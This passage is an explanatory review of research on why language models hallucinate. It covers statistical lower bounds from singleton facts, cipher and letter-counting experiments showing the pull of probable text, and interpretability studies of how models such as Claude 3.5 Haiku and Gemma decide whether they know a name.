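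Kalai and Vempala introduced this link in 2024, for models without prompts or abstentions. Their example is a post that records who ate what, when, where and why, such as a woman's tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If about half of such posts occur only once in the training text, then about half of the posts of this kind that a calibrated model writes should be invented. They assume that the training text is free of errors, that each document contains at most one fact, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that the facts a model has seen don't help it guess the others. A person who eats the same lunch every day breaks the last assumption, because a model can learn the habit. Arithmetic breaks it too. A model can learn the rule for deciding which of two numbers is larger, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such comparisons wrong.

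### From singletons to a minimum error rate

Theorem 3 adds prompts and abstentions. Each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and "I don't know" always counts as valid. With N training examples, a singleton rate sr and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, any training algorithm satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

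err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues prove this in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The main step treats the missing birthdays as if they were chosen after training, which is valid because training can't depend on an answer that the training data doesn't contain. Whatever the model has learned, it will then do no better than a coin toss, on average, at judging whether a date is valid for someone whose birthday is missing. Theorem 1 converts that 50% misclassification rate into an error rate close to the whole missing share, which the Good–Turing method estimates.

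They also describe a calibrated algorithm that nearly reaches the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen. For an unseen question, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. The table gives both bounds for a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration (δ = 0).

| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Maximum for the memorising algorithm |
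|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none (the formula is below zero) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| no limit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7%, well below the headline figure of 20%. It approaches 20% only when there are very many examples and many more than 364 wrong answers. The guarantee is lower for smaller training sets because the proof has to allow for bad luck in the sample, and that allowance is larger when there are fewer examples. This doesn't mean that a smaller training set would lead to fewer errors.

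For capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound gives no information. The memorising algorithm shows that a calibrated model could know them, but doesn't guarantee that a model will. Kalai and colleagues treat the low error rate on capitals as a familiar observation; they didn't measure it.

Theorem 3 also explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. Writers abstain when they don't know something. A calibrated model learns to abstain as often as they do on a given kind of question, but the facts it doesn't know are different from the ones they don't know. If writers give a date 90% of the time, the model will give one about 90% of the time too, whether or not it has seen the date.

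### Testing the prediction on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough that they could control every fact in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied how often the facts were repeated, drew 10,000 examples to train each model, and had it generate 10,000 lists. Any list that didn't match a true one counted as a hallucination.

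As the share of once-only facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, but the size of this one is harder to interpret, because a perfectly calibrated model trained only on once-only facts should be wrong almost every time. These models also became less calibrated as that share rose, which lowers the theoretical minimum hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality to guide which quantities they varied and chose not to check it strictly.

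They then fine-tuned four small transformers (two sizes each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2) on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with fewer such facts learned faster and hallucinated less.

Miao and Kearns also made the models less calibrated on purpose. With a once-only share of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. The hallucination rate of the smaller T5 model fell by roughly 40%. Repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it generates uncertain ones less often when it writes freely. With GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem,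 since miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but doesn't guarantee that a model reaches it. GPT-2 is much closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% reduction is a poor guide to how repetition would affect them.

The reduction would also be little help to someone who asks for one particular birthday. A model writing freely can choose to write about someone familiar instead of a stranger, but a direct question removes that choice. Consistent with this, T5's error rate on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition, when it would otherwise have kept falling slowly.

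The *Nature* paper cites this study as largely confirming the theory. The study is useful evidence, but not entirely independent. Its published version (*PNAS*, February 2026) names the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. The study also tests fine-tuning on highly regular facts, not the pretraining of a large model on ordinary text.

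### Base models, assistants and invented references

The bound applies to a base model that imitates its training text. People mostly use assistants, which post-training has moved away from that imitation, and the theorem does not rule out an assistant that abstains whenever it lacks an answer. In a part of their preprint headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", Kalai and colleagues describe a hypothetical system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would make no errors but would be badly calibrated to ordinary text.

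The theory therefore explains why a base model would guess at Kalai's birthday, but not why DeepSeek-V3, an assistant told to answer only if it knew, still gave a date. DeepSeek's July 2026 update to V4 Flash cut the model's wrong answers while its accuracy stayed the same, which shows that developers have some control over guessing after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to the way benchmarks score answers.

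Invented references are harder to explain with this theory. Fabricated articles and court cases are among the best-known hallucinations, and one court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up. But authors want people to notice their work, so a published article usually appears in many places, including indexes, reference lists, institutional pages and its author's CV. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and the theory gives no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent them.

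Kalai and his co-authors respond that the theorem gives only a minimum, and that errors above it can have other causes. They attribute errors in references to poor models. A network has to store an enormous number of facts in a limited number of parameters, and it is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text. Their framework does cover poor models in general. For example, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is not one of the previous two words. If "He" and "She" are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. They explain letter-counting mistakes similarly, since models receive tokens rather than letters.

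This answer is consistent, but it weakens the claim that rarity is the main cause of hallucination. If models invent references to works that the training text mentions many times, the singleton rate can't predict how often they do it. The claim that references are repeated is also based on how researchers publicise their work, and a count from a training corpus would help to check it. If models mostly confuse or invent references in areas where each work appears only a few times, rarity may still matter, through weak memory rather than missing facts.

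### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) draw a stronger conclusion from the theory of computation. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, they argue that every language model that a computer can run will hallucinate on some inputs. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, summarises the proof and reports that the result holds whatever the model's design, training data or prompting, and that it implies no such model can stop itself from hallucinating.

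A simpler result shows why computability matters. In 1936 and 1937, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer every yes-or-no question of certain kinds. One example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop. A system that has to answer "yes" or "no" to every question of this kind must get at least one wrong, because otherwise it would be the general method that can't exist. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats this as standard background and distinguishes it from Xu and colleagues' framework.

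These results have very little bearing on birthdays. A finite table could hold the birthday of everyone alive, so a computer can answer the question. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't account for hallucinations on problems that models can compute, and that it offers little insight from a probabilistic perspective.

A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs without being wrong often. One that failed only on prompts longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many prompts, but probably no user would ever notice. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the computability result but prove that the probability of hallucination can be made negligible with enough training data of sufficient quality. That condition is hard to meet for one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala's argument applies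 to data that is perfectly accurate but incomplete, and more text will keep bringing in new people whose birthdays appear only once.

The most direct reply to Xu and colleagues is that a system can abstain. Imamura agrees that this avoids false answers and asks how many questions such a system can still answer. In his example, a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain or say anything about the rest. Its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, which a classical theorem shows no such program can do. So a program that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

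A program can search through all possible proofs and will eventually find one if it exists, but if a statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, the search never ends. A program that has to reply in finite time must give up at some point, and it will sometimes give up too early. In simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can settle every statement. Imamura stresses that his result describes the worst case and doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

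His result applies to any computable system, including a language model combined with a search engine, so adding search doesn't remove the limit on undecidable questions. This undercuts the 2025 survey's inference from the inevitability theorem that external aids such as document retrieval are indispensable. Retrieval is still useful because it can supply a birthday that the model never learned.

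### Breadth and validity

A system that answers questions can avoid errors by abstaining, but language models also have to write new sentences. Kalai and colleagues summarise results from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. The second failure is called mode collapse. The model that repeats only 800 known birthdays is a simple example, since everything it says is true but it will never state any of the other 200.

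Losing that breadth does no harm for birthdays, because no one wants a model to produce dates it hasn't learned. The loss would be serious for most other writing, because a useful model has to write sentences, programs and proofs that don't appear in its training text. Simply making a model stay close to what it has seen would probably reduce both its made-up facts and its ability to solve new problems. Miao and Kearns raise a similar concern about their own method, since heavy repetition of training examples might interfere with learning general rules such as those of arithmetic.

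The trade-off would matter less if a model could distinguish the kinds of new statements that are safe to generate from those that aren't. Kalai and Vempala compare a made-up book title with the inequality 17 < 124398. Both may be new, but a person knows that the inequality can be worked out and the title can't. They think language models might be able to represent the same distinction, because other researchers have detected hallucinations from a model's internal activity, token probabilities and answers to follow-up questions.

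## Decoding a cipher and counting letters: when a probable answer displaces the correct one

Models sometimes give false answers even when the prompt contains everything they need, so rare facts can't explain every error. In a simple cipher, for example, each letter of the answer follows from a rule the user has stated. GPT-4 still sometimes replied with a fluent sentence almost unrelated to the coded message. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces such failures to next-word prediction. "Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, and the "embers" are the effects this training leaves on tasks that don't look like prediction.

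### The argument from the training task

McCoy and colleagues borrow their method from cognitive science and biology, where researchers often explain a system by the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, and it does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored food. Problems can arise when a system takes on a new use. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, and some biologists attribute human back pain to walking on two.

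Language models learn by predicting internet text, and people then use them to decode ciphers or sort lists. The researchers set post-training aside because it is much shorter than pretraining, and they conjecture that it shapes a model less.

They turn this into predictions with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

Here the input is a coded message and the output is a candidate answer. P(input) is the same for every candidate, so only the other two terms on the right matter. P(output), the prior, is how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the message. P(input | output), the likelihood, measures how well the answer fits the message. In a cipher, the likelihood is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so the prior shouldn't matter. But a neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly 0, and if several candidates have a nonzero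 likelihood, the prior helps decide between them.

### One word in rot-13

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, wrapping around from Z to A. People in online forums commonly use rot-13, which moves letters 13 places, to hide hints and spoilers.

One of the researchers' test messages decodes to "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons," an ordinary sentence with one word changed. In rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Decoding it means subtracting 13 from each letter's position in the alphabet and adding 26 if the result is below 1.

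| Coded letter | p | u | n | a | g | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 16 | 21 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 18 | 17 |
| Position after the shift | 3 | 8 | 1 | 14 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Decoded letter | c | h | a | n | t | e | d |

GPT-4 gave "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13, "changed" would be "punatrq", so the two words differ by one coded letter.

Some made-up numbers show how the prior can outweigh the likelihood. Suppose the model estimates the likelihood of the message at 0.95 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", and that "changed" is 100 times as probable as "chanted" in this sentence. Multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative prior gives 0.95 for "chanted" and 5 for "changed", so "changed" gets about 84% of the probability. If the model decodes more precisely and gives "changed" a likelihood of only 0.001, that share falls to about 9%, and it would reach zero only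 if the likelihood were zero.

The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the mistake didn't come from random sampling. The model rated the wrong word as the most probable. Favoring the more probable word usually helps with real messages, because people encode far more sentences about changed names than about chanted ones.

### Three predictions

The argument leads to three predictions about tasks with a single correct answer:

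- Models will do better when the correct output is probable text.
- They will do better on tasks that are common in the training text, because they have had more practice at them and their likelihood estimates are less noisy.
- They will sometimes do better when the input is probable text. This effect should be weaker, because neural networks often cope well with new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

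The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tests five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) on eleven tasks. For the sentence tasks, the researchers took probable sentences from a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical alternatives to make less probable sentences, then shuffled the words of these to make the least probable ones. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each condition had 100 sentences.

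GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the probability of the correct answer:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Shuffled sentences are an extreme test, and people might make mistakes on them too. Sentences with one changed word are closer to normal use because they are still grammatical, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues note that people also process probable sentences more easily. They suspect that the effect is smaller in people, but they didn't give people the same tasks.

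Input probability mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones, and most other tasks showed little or no effect. The exception was a test that asked for the birthdays of public figures. No rule can supply a birthday, so only experience with the particular input counts. The effect of rare facts therefore fits the same scheme.

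### Common and rare shifts

Someone who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12, because the method is the same. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, and Julius Caesar used 3. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of the messages for each of these three shifts and less than 3% for each of the other 22.

In one of the failures, the message was "Iqxx, uf ime zaf qjmofxk bxmzzqp rday ftq nqsuzzuzs," which uses a shift of 12 and means "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first word is enough to rule this out, because the two Xs have to decode to the same letter and "Wait" doesn't end in a double letter. GPT-4's first four words have the right lengths, and "not" is correct, but the rest of the answer doesn't match the message.

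For a message encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The Bayesian argument predicts this for a model that can get almost nothing from the coded text, because all candidates then fit about equally well and a famous quotation has a high prior. Both answers are hallucinations, since GPT-4 presented each as the content of a message that doesn't contain it.

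Part of the success with rot-13 may come from its symmetry. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward gives the same result as moving 13 back, and a model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer. This can't explain why GPT-4 also did well on shifts of 1 and 3. Models also did better on the more common version of tasks that don't involve ciphers. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. All five models sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in web text.

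McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks and examples are harder for language models than others. They expect better prompts, or the ability to run a short program, to raise the scores. In their tests, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's scores on the ciphers but did not remove either effect.

### What changed with reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests. o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable.

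Both figures are far above GPT-4's 51% and 13%, but whether the effect of probability shrank depends on the measure. GPT-4 was about four times as likely to be right on probable sentences as on improbable ones, and o1-preview about twice as likely. But the gap in accuracy grew from 38 to 45 percentage points, and the ratio of error rates also grew. GPT-4's error rate was less than twice as high on improbable sentences as on probable ones, while o1-preview's was more than six times as high.

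The advantage of common tasks clearly shrank with o1-preview, which did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. A difference appeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the encoded sentences were less probable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12.

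The length of o1-preview's hidden reasoning was another sign of difficulty. OpenAI didn't show users the reasoning steps but did report how many tokens they took. The model was almost equally accurate at making acronyms from the first letters of words (100%) and from the second letters (99.9%), but using second letters took far more tokens.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability could still affect a reasoning model. The model generates its reasoning steps as text, so it may favour probable text at each step. It may also choose between possible solutions partly by how plausible the result looks. Either could lead the model to replace "chanted" with "changed" after decoding every letter correctly. The researchers couldn't see the steps, so they couldn't tell which effect was responsible.

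### Cipher tests from 2025 and 2026

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 25 seven-letter words at each of the 25 shifts. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right, GPT-4o got 80%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 98.4% at its highest setting, or about ten mistakes in 625 words. Even if all ten were on the 22 rarer shifts, o3-mini would have been right on about 98% of those, so the large gap between common and rare shifts had nearly disappeared for short, probable words.

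Sentences are harder than single words, though. If a model gets each word right 98.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get every word of a nine-word sentence right only about 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues used only words that a language model rates as probable, so their scores don't show how accurate a model is when the correct answer is improbable.

The study was mainly about prompts. The researchers had each model write general instructions for the task from three example questions without answers, and then follow those instructions. This raised Llama's score from 44% to 61%. Across the models tested, the gains were larger on less common shifts, possibly because the instructions covered the step from A back to Z. So part of the trouble with rare shifts was that models didn't reliably apply a method they could describe.

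Reasoning models also did better with Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. It is as simple as a Caesar shift but rarer in training text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, and concludes that reasoning models generalise better to unfamiliar substitutions. But o4-mini did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, so reasoning training can't be the only way to do well on Atbash.

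Two studies from 2026 test more directly what models rely on when the evidence is weak. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters favour no shift, so any steady preference must come from the model. Each model clearly preferred certain shifts, and these preferences differed between models. This supports the idea that models have a prior, although Griffiths also co-wrote the "embers" papers and the models tested are much smaller than current chatbots.

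In *Rashid* (2026), researchers encoded Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts with an unknown letter substitution and asked a model to name the language. The model consistently guessed English. It often identified Polish texts correctly, though, so evidence could override its preference for English.

Other failures are consistent with the argument but don't test it. *CipherBank* (2025) found that every model it tested made many errors when decrypting names. A surname is hard to predict from its context, so a prior over text helps little and may favour a more common name. Another possible explanation is that models do badly on anything new. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) lists both explanations, and found that popular large models did worse than simple language models on newly invented language problems. The simple models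 also predict text, so prediction alone can't explain that result. A more likely cause is what the large models had learned from other text, or had failed to learn about new problems.

None of these later studies repeats the comparison between probable and improbable sentences, so the 45-point gap in o1-preview remains the most direct evidence about reasoning models, though it is two years old. Newer models may decode short sentences so precisely that the gap has closed. If so, the worked example suggests that the gap would reappear on longer or harder messages, where decoding is less certain.

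### Counting letters

Letter counting also seems simple and has one correct answer, but it poses an extra difficulty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number, if it knew. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Like the invented birthdays, DeepSeek-V3's answers changed between trials, even though the word was in the prompt.

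A model receives the word DEEPSEEK as a few tokens rather than eight letters. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split it into D, EEP, SEE and K. Each token reaches the model as an arbitrary number, which doesn't show, for example, that EEP contains two Es. To count a letter, the model has to learn each token's spelling from other text, then recall those spellings and add up the matches.

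Models learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled. McCoy and colleagues gave their models a spelling test before using tasks that involve single letters, and concluded that the models reliably encode the spelling of their tokens. The forum post *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* examines an older open model. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model, and in GPT-J it has 4,096 entries. The post describes 26 very simple classifiers, one for each letter, which use only this list to predict whether a token contains the letter. They did almost as well as more complex classifiers. To count the E's in a word, however, a model needs to know how many each token contains, not just whether it contains any, and then has to combine the counts.

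DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the count right. Kalai and colleagues report that it wrote the word out letter by letter and then went through the letters. Once a model has written "D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K", each letter is a separate piece of text, and the model can count them one by one. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so neither the tokens nor the pretraining can account for the difference. The instruction to give just the number kept V3 from writing out the word, while R1 could do so in its reasoning before it answered. The comparison therefore shows that spelling out the word can help, but not that V3 would have failed if the user had asked it to spell first.

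Developers choose how to split text into tokens before training, and that choice is separate from the training objective. A model that predicted text one character at a time would have the same objective, and its input would represent every D separately. The DEEPSEEK mistake is therefore weak evidence that next-token prediction causes false answers.

Tokenization doesn't fully explain counting errors, though. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in two strings, one of 30 letters and one of 29, and it answered 30 both times. Tokenization obscures the letters in both strings, but 30 is much more common in text than 29. When the researchers had models count the words in lists instead, accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number is in text (0.84) than with how large it is (0.70). Words are easier to tell apart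 in tokens than letters are, so those peaks are better evidence than the letter counts that output probability affects the answer.

### Is a next-token predictor right only by luck?

GPT-4's correct count of 30 letters looks like luck, since the model gave the same number when it was wrong. Some critics take a similar view of everything language models produce. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random) in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They describe a language model as stitching together pieces of text according to statistics about how words combine, "without any reference to meaning". Hicks, Humphries and Slater call the output "bullshit" partly because they think one process produces both the true and the false answers. If the process selects text for being probable rather than true, the argument goes,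 its true answers only happen to be true.

The cipher results give this view some support. Hamlet's speech is what we would expect a text predictor to produce when it can't decode the message, and a reader couldn't tell it from a correct decoding by its wording.

But the same results are also evidence against luck. GPT-4 correctly decoded about 13 of 100 shuffled sentences. In a shuffled sentence like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", even someone who knew the nine words, and which came first and last, could arrange the other seven in 5,040 ways. Guessing probable text would almost never produce such a sentence, so GPT-4 must have used the coded letters, however unreliably. Its failure on 22 of the 25 shifts suggests that it had learned a narrow skill rather than the general method. McCoy and colleagues themselves call it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode rot-13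 at all.

The argument from luck also treats a training objective as a description of what the trained model does. The objective rewards a model for giving high probability to the next token, but doesn't specify how the model computes that probability. A model can complete "17 + 34 =" from memory, or with a procedure that also works for sums it hasn't seen. The objective alone can't explain why Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well while GPT-4 decoded almost none, since both models began with next-token prediction.

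Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) gave a clearer demonstration by training a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Inside the model, they found a representation of which pieces were where. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The model had learned to track the state of the game because this improved its predictions. The experiment shows that prediction can produce such a mechanism, but it may not do so for every subject, since web text lacks Othello's simple and complete rules. Models can also score well by relying on accidental patterns in a test, which is why the rare versions of tasks are useful.

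Kalai and colleagues object to a different part of the argument. They point out that people also speak one word at a time, and nobody takes this as a sign that people are merely completing sentences. Their lower bound on errors doesn't depend on writing word by word. On their account, pretraining is still to blame, but because of the text the model learns to imitate rather than the order in which it writes.

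McCoy and colleagues make a similar concession, although their title names autoregression. They expect any system that models text to be sensitive to the probability of its output, and any system that learns statistically to do better on common tasks. So their experiments don't distinguish the effects of next-token prediction from those of other ways of learning from text. A model that produced whole sentences at once could also turn "chanted" into "changed".

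The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that the phrase "only next-token prediction" describes pretraining and ignores post-training, which makes models follow instructions and makes them more likely to answer accurately. A model such as o1 still produces one token after another, but reinforcement learning has changed which tokens are probable. In this training, a correct decoding of a cipher can earn a reward even if it is an odd sentence. This rewards correctness directly, and o1-preview's scores suggest that it helped a great deal but did not remove the earlier bias towards probable text.

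Bender and colleagues' claim about meaning is harder to test, and accuracy can't settle it. A pocket calculator adds reliably without understanding what numbers refer to. A model could likewise lack understanding in their sense and still be reliable on a task for which it has learned a sound method. It matters more to a user whether the method still works on unusual questions. One way to test this is to change a cipher's shift from 13 to 12.

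The Bayesian argument explains which wrong answer a model is likely to give, but not why GPT-4 recited *Hamlet* instead of saying that it couldn't decode the message. To abstain at the right moment, a model needs an internal signal that its decoding has failed, and training that links this signal to an admission. Before answering, o1-preview generated more tokens for improbable sentences than for probable ones, which hints that it has such a signal.

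## An unfamiliar name: how a model decides whether it knows

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that depends on whether the model recognises a name and affects whether it declines to answer. Haiku is a small model that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, released in October 2024.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When they posed this as a user's question, Haiku produced an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. In ordinary text, a sentence that starts this way nearly always names a sport, so pretraining rewards a guess. They attribute the apology to post-training, and they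 looked for the part of the network that produces it.

### Features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

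An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features raise or lower the activity of others on a single prompt, and which make a particular next token more likely. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph describes the imitation, not Haiku itself, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

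### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

In the graph for the question about Batkin, features related to sport push Haiku towards naming a sport. A competing group, labelled "can't answer", pushes it towards "I apologize". Features that respond to almost any question in a chat activate the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features strengthen that group. They also seem to be on by default, since the tokens of the name and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them.

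Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" groups. With the refusal suppressed, the sports features prevail and Haiku answers "Basketball". On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing has suppressed its default refusal, so it doesn't have to detect that the name is unknown.

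The researchers tested the account by raising or suppressing groups of features:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
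| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Raise "unknown name" | Not enough to make it decline |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Raise "known answer" | Makes up an answer instead of declining |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit. The third does not, because features that promote refusal for Batkin should have promoted it for Jordan too.

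### A familiar name and a missing fact

The last two rows come from a hallucination that Haiku produced without any interference. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers.

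Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised his name, and that this suppressed the refusal even though it couldn't name a paper of his. Some made-up numbers show why weak recognition can be enough. Suppose the push towards an answer has a strength of 3 and the default refusal has a strength of 5. If Jordan's name reduces the refusal to 0 and Karpathy's reduces it to 2, the push towards an answer is stronger in both cases.

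Whether a model recognizes a name is a reasonable guide to whether it knows a fact about that person, because text that frequently mentions someone usually contains many facts about them. The guide fails when the question asks for a fact that the text rarely gives. This may be why DeepSeek-V3 made up birthdays for Adam Kalai, whose name is on many papers that probably don't give his birthday. That explanation is a guess, since Kalai and colleagues recorded only the model's answers.

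Rarity is a less likely cause of the Karpathy error, because his papers are widely cited. Haiku may have learned one of their titles and still given the title of a more famous paper. The experiment shows how the refusal was suppressed, but not that Haiku lacked the right answer.

### Known and unknown names in open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameters, so outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments. But in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose parameters are public.

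The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did, separately for each category. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and picked the top one, which ruled out features that worked only for films, for example. To find a feature for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.

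In Gemma 2 2B, "12 Angry Men" activates the known-name feature, while "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activate the unknown-name feature.

The team then added one of these features to the activity of Gemma's chat version while it processed questions about 100 unknown things. Ten random features served as a comparison. In the 2B model, the unknown-name feature raised refusals to nearly 100%. The known-name feature lowered them only slightly, but removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights lowered them a great deal. The larger Gemma and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

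These features came from Gemma's base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining alone teaches a model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training then connects this distinction to refusal. The distinction helps a model predict the next token because specific facts are more likely to follow a familiar name.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the features affect how Gemma retrieves facts. Components called attention heads copy information from the name to where the model produces its answer. These heads put more weight on known names than on unknown ones, and raising the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for known names. Familiarity may therefore affect both whether the model declines to answer and how well it retrieves the fact.

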